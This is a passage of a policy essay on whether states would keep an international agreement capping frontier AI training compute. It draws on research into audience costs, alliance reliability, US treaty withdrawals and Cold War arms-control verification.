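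Voters may also care more about the policy than about the promise. Chaudoin (2012) tested this in *Promises or Policies?* with a survey experiment on trade. People with strong views about trade restrictions reacted little when they learned that a restriction would break an international agreement, while those without strong views were more likely to object. If most voters came to hold firm opinions on AI, the public's dislike of broken promises might therefore do less to protect an agreement.

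Survey respondents also know exactly what the president promised, which is often unclear in real politics. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez, Iran hostage and Cuban missile crises, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague so they could retreat. Their publics cared more about the outcome than about whether leaders did what they had said, and cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not understand democratic politics the way the theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that wanted peace punished its leader merely for failing to carry out a threat.

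A treaty with a numerical limit should leave much less room for excuses than a loosely defined promise of pacing. A president who had agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP could not easily claim that the promise was unclear. Lawyers could still argue that a particular run was research, or that further training of an old model did not count.

The objection about outcomes is harder to answer. If a secret training run produced a model that protected the country from cyberattacks and gave it a large military advantage, many voters might forgive the violation or even approve of it. The domestic penalty could therefore be smallest for the violations that a government is most tempted to commit.

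The Iran-Contra scandal suggests that audience costs can be large and still not deter. In November 1986, a Lebanese magazine revealed that the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran, although Reagan had said he would make no concessions to terrorists. His approval fell from 67% to 46% within a month in polls by The New York Times and CBS News, and Congress held months of hearings. The prospect of this reaction had not prevented the sales, probably because the officials involved expected to keep them secret. Domestic punishment depends on detection just as foreign punishment does, so a large loss if caught (L) does little to deter a government that believes the probability of detection (p) is close to zero.

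### Autocrats who can lose office

Weeks argues that most studies had compared democracies with an imaginary average dictator. Many authoritarian leaders depend on officials or generals who can remove them. A plotter who acts alone may go to prison, so these people need a large enough group to succeed safely. They can coordinate when the leader does not control the secret police and they expect to keep their jobs under a successor. For the risk of removal to make a leader's word more credible, foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

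The Soviet elite met these conditions in 1964. The officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev first secured the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not personally control, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung, by contrast, filled high offices with relatives and loyal associates who would probably have lost power with them.

To test the idea, Weeks used records of 1,582 military disputes after 1945. She asked how often the target of a threat or a use of force responded with military action of its own. A target that believes a threat should resist less often. After allowing for the balance of power, distance, alliances and other factors, she estimated these chances of resistance for a typical dispute over policy:

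| Government making the challenge | Chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

In a personalist dictatorship, one person controls appointments and the security services. How democratic the authoritarian governments were did not explain the differences among them. Weeks concludes that stable democracies have no clear advantage over most authoritarian governments in making threats believable.

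Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) point out in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* that many of the disputes in the usual data contain no explicit threat, and that a target that takes no military action has not necessarily given in. They instead examined 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other states. This result weakens the case for a democratic advantage, and the problems with the usual data also make Weeks's percentages less informative than they look.

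If Weeks is right, the reliability of China's promises depends heavily on how its politics work now. China is a single-party state, but its legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping has repeatedly purged senior generals. Weeks treats purges and personal control over appointments as signs that elites cannot hold a leader to account. *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* uses a related test based on whether an alternative ruler is available and how difficult it is to mobilise against the present one. On either test, outsiders have less reason to expect China's elite to punish a broken promise than they would under a more collective leadership.

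Secret violations are another problem for the idea of autocratic audiences. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise the public cannot reliably learn whether a foreign policy has failed. Weeks had already argued that senior officials do not need newspapers to know that their leader made a threat and retreated. They would probably know about a forbidden training run too. But they might well have approved it, in which case they would have little reason to punish the leader unless foreign governments found out and penalized the country. A democratic opposition is more useful because it has something to gain from exposing the violation.

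### Whether democracies keep their alliances

Alliances resemble arms control agreements more than threats do, because governments write down their obligations to one another and may later find them burdensome. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than alliances between non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. However, an alliance can last for decades without being tested by war, and the democracies' alliances may have lasted longer because their members had more interests in common. An agreement between the United States and China would pair a democracy with a non-democracy, and mixed alliances showed no such advantage.

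In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) examined conflicts between 1816 and 1944 in which the terms of an alliance required a state to act. Democracies were less likely than other states to break their word, and minor powers were less likely to do so than major ones. States of all kinds became more likely to break an alliance when their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. That finding is a concern for an AI agreement, which would join two major powers whose relative position could change within a few years.

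*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009), examines how changes of leader affected alliances between 1919 and 1989. When a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous one, non-democracies became more likely to break off an alliance early, but democracies did not. This counts against the common worry that elections make democratic promises short-lived. Democracies may be steadier because their leaders must satisfy a broad coalition and work through the same institutions as the previous government.

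Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. They found that democracies were less likely to aid allies at war. They argue that this is because different groups win political arguments at different times. The majority that welcomes an alliance when it requires nothing of them may not be the majority that decides whether to send troops. A dictator who keeps the same supporters throughout may be more consistent.

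Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Leeds read the treaties to see whether a particular war triggered the obligation. A state that stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has broken no promise, but it may look unreliable in a broader count of who joined the fighting. Leeds's measure is therefore closer to a measure of compliance with an arms agreement. It does not show whether democratic institutions make governments keep difficult promises or only make them careful about what they promise.

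These studies can't settle whether democracies would cheat secretly, because everyone can see whether an ally's army arrives. They also concern promises to help a friend, whereas an AI agreement would require a government to limit its own development for the benefit of a rival. The evidence supports a modest expectation that democracies will usually honour a formal commitment while it remains in force, but how long it remains in force is a separate question.

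### How the United States leaves agreements

Under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. Getting that consent can make a promise more believable, since it shows support from both parties, but the requirement also makes promises hard to make. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, leaving it far short of two-thirds.

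Presidents often avoid this obstacle by making executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote. Julian Nyarko (2019) compared several thousand American agreements in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* and found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Presidents may choose the treaty form when support is already broad, so the Senate vote may not be the cause. Even a large Senate majority has not prevented a later president from leaving:

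| Agreement | How the United States joined | How it left |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Senate vote of 88–2 | Notice in December 2001, exit in June 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Senate vote of 93–5 | Notice in February 2019, exit in August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Senate consent | Notice in May 2020, exit in November 2020 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | President's decision | Announcement in May 2018, no notice period |

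The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush wanted to build such defences, so he withdrew under a clause that allowed either party to leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued him, but a federal court dismissed the case. The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and in 1979 the Supreme Court had declined to decide a similar dispute over a defence treaty with Taiwan. American courts may enforce a treaty against companies while it is in effect, but they have not stopped a president from ending one.

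In the INF case, the Trump administration accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Withdrawing in response to a violation may strengthen an agreement in the long run, because a treaty doesn't deter violations if nobody responds to them. This exit is therefore weaker evidence of American unreliability than the other three.

Congress tried to slow the US exit from the Open Skies Treaty, which let member countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A 2019 law required the Trump administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The administration considered this requirement unconstitutional and did not comply. The exit took effect 19 days after Joe Biden, who had criticised it, won the presidential election. His administration decided not to rejoin.

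The Iran deal had the weakest domestic foundation. It limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment rather than a treaty. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". This is close to the signal Schultz describes, because the opposition told a foreign government that it did not support the promise. Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and left it in 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. His supporters saw leaving as keeping a promise, so audience costs pushed him to leave.

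These four cases show that a change of president can undo a promise even when the other side has complied, though they don't show that the United States leaves most of its agreements. China saw this happen as a party to the Iran deal. Congress could offer a future partner somewhat more assurance. In December 2023 it passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar provision could protect an AI agreement, but nobody has yet tested in court whether such a law would bind a president who ignored it.

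### Why a rival may fear lawful withdrawal

Lawful withdrawal is usually less dangerous than secret cheating, which gives one state an advantage while the others still obey. A state that withdraws lawfully gives notice, so the others can respond before the agreement ends. But better inspection cannot prevent withdrawal, and the other states may already have made sacrifices they cannot reverse, such as closing a data centre, letting researchers leave or revealing how many chips they own.

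A small calculation shows when the risk of withdrawal makes an agreement not worth joining. Suppose that a state gains S in each year that the agreement lasts, suffers a single loss D when its partner leaves, and expects the partner to leave with probability h in any year. The agreement lasts 1/h years on average, so joining is worthwhile when

S/h > D, or h < S/D.

Suppose there is a one in four chance that each American presidential election leads to withdrawal. Spread evenly over four years, that is about 7% a year. With S = 1 and D = 5, the state can tolerate a risk of up to 20% a year, so it should join. If a sudden American exit would leave it far behind in AI, D might be 20, in which case it could tolerate only 5% a year and should refuse. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that people value distant gains less, but it shows why a state might reject an agreement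 with a partner it fully expects to obey the rules.

Negotiators can reduce D. If a training run takes a month, a notice period of six months would give the other side time to react. But the departing state could use those six months to build data centres and prepare its training data, then begin a very large run on the day its obligations ended. To counter this, the agreement could let the others suspend their own limits as soon as they receive notice, and could keep inspectors in place until the exit takes effect.

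American officials would thus tend to worry that China is concealing a training run that no opposition party or newspaper would expose, while Chinese officials would have more reason to worry that the next American president will not honour the agreement. Openness helps to expose hidden training runs but does little to keep a president in an agreement, since a free press can report a coming withdrawal but cannot prevent it. Closed states can also change policy suddenly. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that non-democracies, rather than democracies, broke off alliances when a leader with new supporters took over.

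### How AI could weaken the checks

All of this assumes that legislatures, courts and voters will keep their present powers over governments that have very capable AI. In June 2026, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could give someone enormous power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight". A fully automated drone force might obey an unlawful order that soldiers might refuse. AI could also combine information already for sale into detailed profiles of every citizen, something current civil-liberties law did not anticipate. Either change could happen quickly or in secret.

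A similar problem could arise inside a forbidden AI project. In the earlier calculation, 200 people who understood the project, each with a 1% chance of reporting it, gave an 87% chance of at least one report. If AI systems did most of the research and only 20 people understood the project, the chance would fall to 18%. The government would need fewer people to cooperate, so fewer would be in a position to refuse. An open society could therefore lose much of its advantage even if its laws on the press and whistleblowers stayed the same.

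The speed of AI development also weakens legislatures. Amodei observes that AI can change beyond recognition in the years that Congress may take to pass a law. If an agreement needed a new compute threshold every year, Congress would probably let the president set it. The agreement could then keep pace with the technology, but a president could also loosen the limit without anyone's consent.

Amodei proposes several protections. Courts or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and governments would not use fully autonomous weapons at home. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice as capable as the government's. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of AI, and he wants checks on both, including companies such as his own. These measures protect citizens from their rulers and would help an arms agreement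 only indirectly, by preserving the institutions that could punish a violation.

His foreign policy partly works against checks and balances. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and secure enough computing power for classified work. He would require members to adopt safeguards against repression. But voters and most legislators see the least of classified computing, and a coalition in a hurry to stay ahead would have reasons to expand it.

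In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) doubts that competition with China justifies concentrating power over AI. She argues that the United States can beat China in frontier AI but not in centralisation, because an authoritarian state loses nothing at home by concentrating power. Her main example is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under it, companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency selects through a classified process. Officials circulated the detailed rules privately to a few companies and, according to Stanger, will not publish them. She compares this with China's internet regulator, which also reviews models before release and settles the real terms in private.

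The comparison goes too far in one respect, since American companies can sue, journalists can report on the scheme and Congress can replace it. But courts and voters have trouble enforcing a standard they cannot read. Stanger is also sceptical of overseers that companies create for themselves. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote Facebook's rules on speech without consulting the oversight board his company had set up in 2020. An AI company could treat evaluators the same way if only its own promise kept them there.

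Stanger's alternative is a network of small AI systems run by libraries and other local institutions. Each system would have limited computing power and would shut down on a fixed date unless its community renewed it. This might make citizens less dependent on a few companies, but it would not reveal whether a government was secretly training a frontier model. Her complaint about secret rules matters more for an arms agreement than her proposed network does. If a government classified both the agreed threshold and the record of its own training runs, voters could not know that it had broken its promise, so its leader would have no reason to fear their disapproval.

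## What past arms agreements with closed states show

For most of the Cold War, Soviet citizens could not vote out a leader who broke an arms agreement, and no Soviet newspaper would have reported the violation. The United States still made a series of agreements with the Soviet Union, and later with an increasingly authoritarian Russia. Only some of them failed, so an agreement can work even if not every party is an open society. The failures seem to have depended less on how free Soviet citizens were than on whether outsiders could see what the agreement limited.

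### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). The Soviet government announced this only a day or two before the first explosion, which left the other two countries no time to prepare.

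A permanent ban on nuclear tests was harder to verify. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, but the shock from a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the US government believed the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy.

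The two governments bargained over the number of visits for years. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three a year, compared with the 20 the United States suggested, but in November 1961 it withdrew the offer and accused the West of wanting to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in TIME. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three, believing that the United States would accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963) replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that his negotiator had said eight to ten, already fewer than the 12 to 20 the United States had previously sought. He also promised to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union still would not go above three.

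Both numbers were political judgements and, as Daley points out, neither came from seismology. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

A rough calculation suggests that better instruments would have helped more than extra visits. Suppose seismographs record 70 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 4% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 10% chance. If better instruments reduced the ambiguous tremors to 20, three visits would have a 15% chance. Seismology was improving, and according to The Harvard Crimson, this made the American demand look unwarranted.

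In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* records that the American and British negotiators saw no use in arguing and agreed to a ban with no inspections, which covered only tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspection. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, which refused to join.

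After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the Soviet Union and the United States moved their tests there and continued them for almost three decades. The Soviet Union, a closed state, kept a promise that its rivals could check from outside, but the treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons.

### What satellites could count

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and the other, the ABM Treaty, limited defences against such missiles. The Soviet Union was still thoroughly closed and rejected inspections because it feared espionage, so the two sides relied on satellites and other national technical means to verify compliance, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Each side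 promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide the weapons covered by the agreements from them.

Negotiators limited launchers because satellites can count missile silos but not spare missiles in a warehouse or warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted several warheads to each missile, so warhead numbers rose steeply while launcher numbers stayed within the limits. A compute threshold has the same weakness, since developers can get more capability from each permitted operation.

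The clearest Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty was a radar near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help direct a missile defence. Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building one in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet government claimed that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In 1987 it let American congressmen and journalists tour the unfinished building, and in 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it.

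American analysts used satellite images to find the violation in time to matter, and the radar never went into service. But they took about four years to notice the building, even though it was enormous, and the images alone could not settle the dispute over its purpose. Developers can build a data centre in much less than four years, and its use is harder to infer from its shape.

### A ban without inspectors

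The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites were little help because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley notes.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. Rumours reached the émigré press within months, and the United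 States asked for an explanation in March 1980, but nobody abroad could disprove the official story without visiting the city.

The proof eventually came from insiders. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, when Moscow had been breaking the convention for about 17 years, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. An American-led team then interviewed the victims' families and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

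Openness would probably have made a large difference in Sverdlovsk, where the families had no independent newspaper or legislator to turn to. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near a US Army test range in Utah. The army denied responsibility, but a senator's office soon revealed that the army had been spraying nerve agent there. The affair added to public pressure against chemical and biological weapons, and President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme the following year.

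Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. According to Daley, the negotiations failed partly over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. These obstacles would exist even between democracies.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 INF Treaty required much more access. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Baker adds that maintaining or improving the banned missiles would have required testing them at forbidden ranges, where the other side could track the flights.

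START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. Each side declared where its weapons were, and inspectors visited some of those sites to count and measure the weapons. The INF and START treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. Under New START, inspectors also counted the warheads on individual missiles, which satellites could not do. Baker notes that inspectors visited only declared facilities, so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to find any secret ones.

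Russia later broke the INF Treaty by developing a banned cruise missile. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014, about six years after what American officials believed were the first test flights. The factory inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence discovered the missile before Russia deployed it, but Russia deployed it anyway.

The order of events suggests that glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, contributed less to the success of the INF Treaty than it might seem. A decision by Soviet leaders was enough to let inspectors in. The Soviet Union accepted inspections of some military exercises in 1986 and of missile sites in 1987, before it held contested national elections in 1989 and passed a law abolishing censorship in 1990.

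Glasnost probably made that decision easier because it left less for inspectors to expose. It also helped bring about the admission about Krasnoyarsk. But satellites had already detected the radar, while the biological programme, which they could not detect, continued throughout the glasnost years.

New START is a better test because its inspections worked from 2011 until early 2020, while the Russian government was tightening its control over journalists and the opposition. Glasnost may have helped start inspections, but they continued long after Russia reversed it.

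### The case that arms control must fail

In his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the strategist Colin Gray argued that states need arms control when they are hostile enough to fight, but that the same hostility prevents them from agreeing to anything important. Friendly states can agree easily but have little need to. Dodge and Hochberg think the argument is even stronger for a general-purpose technology such as AI.

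They add that the Soviet Union and Russia had an extremely poor record of compliance. They argue that treaties also restricted what the United States could learn about the weapons covered, so a cheater gained knowledge that the honest side lacked. They also cite Atoms for Peace, an American programme announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. An AI agreement that offers technical help in return for restraint could carry the same risk.

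The Treaty of Versailles, the paper's main historical example, supports a different conclusion. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade tanks, submarines and an air force. Germany in the 1920s was a democracy, and Allied inspectors worked there until early 1927. In December 1926 a member of parliament, Philipp Scheidemann, denounced the army's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union, which the *Manchester Guardian* had already reported. In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article about secret work on military aircraft, and a German court later imprisoned its editor, Carl von Ossietzky.

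A free press and a parliament had exposed violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but the other powers were unwilling to enforce it. When Hitler announced an air force and conscription in 1935, Britain responded within months by agreeing that Germany could build a fleet 35% as large as Britain's.

The agreements that held are the best evidence that Gray goes too far in saying arms control "must fail". The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, kept to limits on missile launchers and destroyed a whole class of missiles. Gray's argument still explains part of the record. The INF Treaty and START I came as the Cold War was ending, and the 1963 and 1972 agreements, though made during intense rivalry, left both sides free to compete in other ways. The record gives little reason to expect rivals to give up a weapon that both consider decisive.

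The successes also make verification look easier than it is, because states mostly sign agreements they expect to be able to verify. For example, if ten possible agreements are easy to verify and would succeed 90% of the time, and ten are hard to verify and would succeed 20% of the time, the average success rate for all twenty is 55%. But if states sign nine of the easy ones and one of the hard ones, the success rate for signed agreements will be about 83%. The test ban fits this pattern, since negotiators removed the part they could not agree how to check. Past success in verifying missile silos therefore does not show that a compute cap can be verified.

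A second bias can also make past agreements look more successful than they were, because historians can count only the violations that somebody discovered. Without Pasechnik's defection and the collapse of the Soviet Union, the Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a success.

### Measuring how intrusive verification was

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have a database of 99 compliance mechanisms, such as inspections, from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. About sixty arms control specialists and students worked with the data for two days in April 2026. Wan, Miars and colleagues used the event to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100, and they published the results in *Trust but Quantify*.

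Their score combines six features of an agreement. The four with the most weight are how many mechanisms it has, how much access inspectors get, how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover, and whether inspections begin automatically or a state can delay or refuse them. The inspectors' independence and provisions for national technical means count for less.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, so governments tend to demand more verification when the danger is greater. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these large exceptions better than the danger of the weapons. American and Soviet negotiators had equal reason and equal ability to demand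 strict checks from each other, whereas treaties with many parties tended to be weaker.

The four highest scores went to START I (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 Iran deal (49). Negotiations for each began with a closed or authoritarian government on the other side, which suggests that verification does not require openness. Governments apparently ask for the most inspection from the states they trust least, and closed states have sometimes accepted it.

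The scores reflect what a treaty provides for, not what happens in practice, so New START still scores 57 even though nobody carried out an inspection during its last five years. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and with only 31 agreements, a few unusual treaties can shift the average.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study who carries out inspections. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many parties used international inspectors 47% of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones did. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore follow the INF model, while a worldwide one would probably need its own organisation.

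Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose such an organisation for AI. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state that has a powerful protector. They also expect recruiting to be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million.

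Wan and colleagues think reporting duties and agreed triggers could transfer to frontier models fairly easily, but they expect governments to find deep inspection of systems and training data much harder to accept.

### What nuclear verification offers AI

Baker is more optimistic, with conditions. He compares three kinds of nuclear verification: IAEA checks on civilian nuclear material, American and Russian missile inspections, and the sensors that detect nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors failed. In the early 1990s, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities while inspectors concentrated on the declared ones. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers to investigate undeclared sites in countries that accepted a new protocol.

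Baker concludes that states should start with a limited verification system for AI that they can strengthen quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for the more important long-range ones. Baker also thinks concerns about secrecy are manageable if engineers can develop ways to check chips without exposing code or data. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear plants are, and the two superpowers even disclosed the locations of their missile bases. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections, for which the IAEA had about $150 million in 2022.

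Timing inspections is harder. The IAEA typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. By the same reasoning, if a site could complete a forbidden training run in 29 days, inspectors would need to check it more than once a month, and preferably monitor it continuously.

Each of the earlier agreements offers something different to an AI agreement:

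| Agreement | What carries over to AI | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | States can limit what they can detect and leave the rest for later | Sensors abroad can pick up a nuclear test, but not a training run |
| SALT I and ABM | Satellites can find large, fixed sites in a closed state | A silo has one purpose, while a data centre has many |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A ban on work that looks civilian needs inspectors or informants | A large training run needs scarce chips and a great deal of power |
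| INF and START I | Inspectors can watch factory exits and count declared equipment | Missiles number in the thousands and AI chips in the millions |
| New START | Limits can outlast inspections for a while | Missile forces change slowly, and AI changes within months |

Daley points out a deeper weakness in the analogy. Some nuclear agreements relied on both sides already being able to destroy each other, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. A government that expects a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has no comparable reason to accept equality.

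### New START after the inspectors left

New START shows that a verified agreement can lose its verification. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and NATO sought its defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, although both sides said they were still observing the treaty's limits.

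For the next three years each side had to rely on its own intelligence. American officials could no longer confirm how many warheads were on Russia's missiles, but they reported no large breach. This is some evidence that a limit can hold without inspections when neither side is in a hurry to exceed it, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if one side were.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer and called for a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. The Kremlin announced the next day that both countries wanted talks soon. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*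 (2026) that six months later Washington had still not accepted the Russian offer.

Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. A day later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, with the United States alone or with China included, according to Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026).

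China has about 600 nuclear warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one, according to the Polish site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*. Beijing says the two larger powers should reduce their stockpiles first. It also has a military reason for secrecy. Because China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, enough of its small force must survive an attack to strike back, and information about the force could help an enemy target it.

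The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway. It warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification. The three countries might start with smaller measures, such as exchanging notice of missile launches, which Russia already does with the other two.

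China hides its missiles because a missile that an enemy can find may be useless in a war. That reason applies less to AI, because a large data centre is visible from space whether or not its owner declares it. China could therefore keep its nuclear forces secret and still benefit from declaring its largest training sites, though it might well object to disclosing what else the computers there were doing.

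## Whether competition with authoritarian states defeats limits

Opponents of an agreement think that China would not declare its training sites honestly, because it would value a secret lead in AI more than the treaty. China might also refuse to sign anything, in which case a limit would slow only the countries that adopted it.

### The case against any limit

Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They reason that it would bind only American companies and that slowing the leader would help China catch up. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the two countries compete in chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity.

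The legal asymmetry does mean that Beijing could ignore a treaty at home, but Soviet leaders could too, and they still kept several agreements that other countries could check from outside. As evidence that China would cheat, Dodge and Hochberg cite its record in trade, where they say it uses agreements to enter foreign markets and state power to protect its own. They also cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model to do 80–90% of the work of attacking about thirty organisations and broke into roughly four. These examples are a good reason not to rely on trust, but they are weaker evidence of how China would behave if others were likely to catch it cheating and punish it.

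The difference between the legal systems could even help an agreement in one respect. Amodei notes in his September essay that some coordination among companies in democracies is legally difficult and would need government support. A one-party state that wanted its companies to slow down could order them to.

The claim that there is nothing to count is hard to reconcile with the policy Dodge and Hochberg recommend. Their plan to deny China chips and manufacturing tools would extend to rented computing, skilled workers and chips already in circulation. Officials could not enforce that without knowing roughly where the chips are, which is also much of what monitors of a compute cap would need to know.

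Skeptics answer that the present export controls are evaded, so a treaty would be too. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to get restricted American chips through cloud services. Inspectors admitted under a treaty should be able to see more than customs officers can. But evasion matters more to a treaty, because export controls that stop most of the chips still slow China, while a treaty that misses one large secret training run could leave the side that complied behind. Weights and engineers are also much harder to track than chips, so this objection is stronger against a ban on research than against a cap on training compute.

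### Staying ahead

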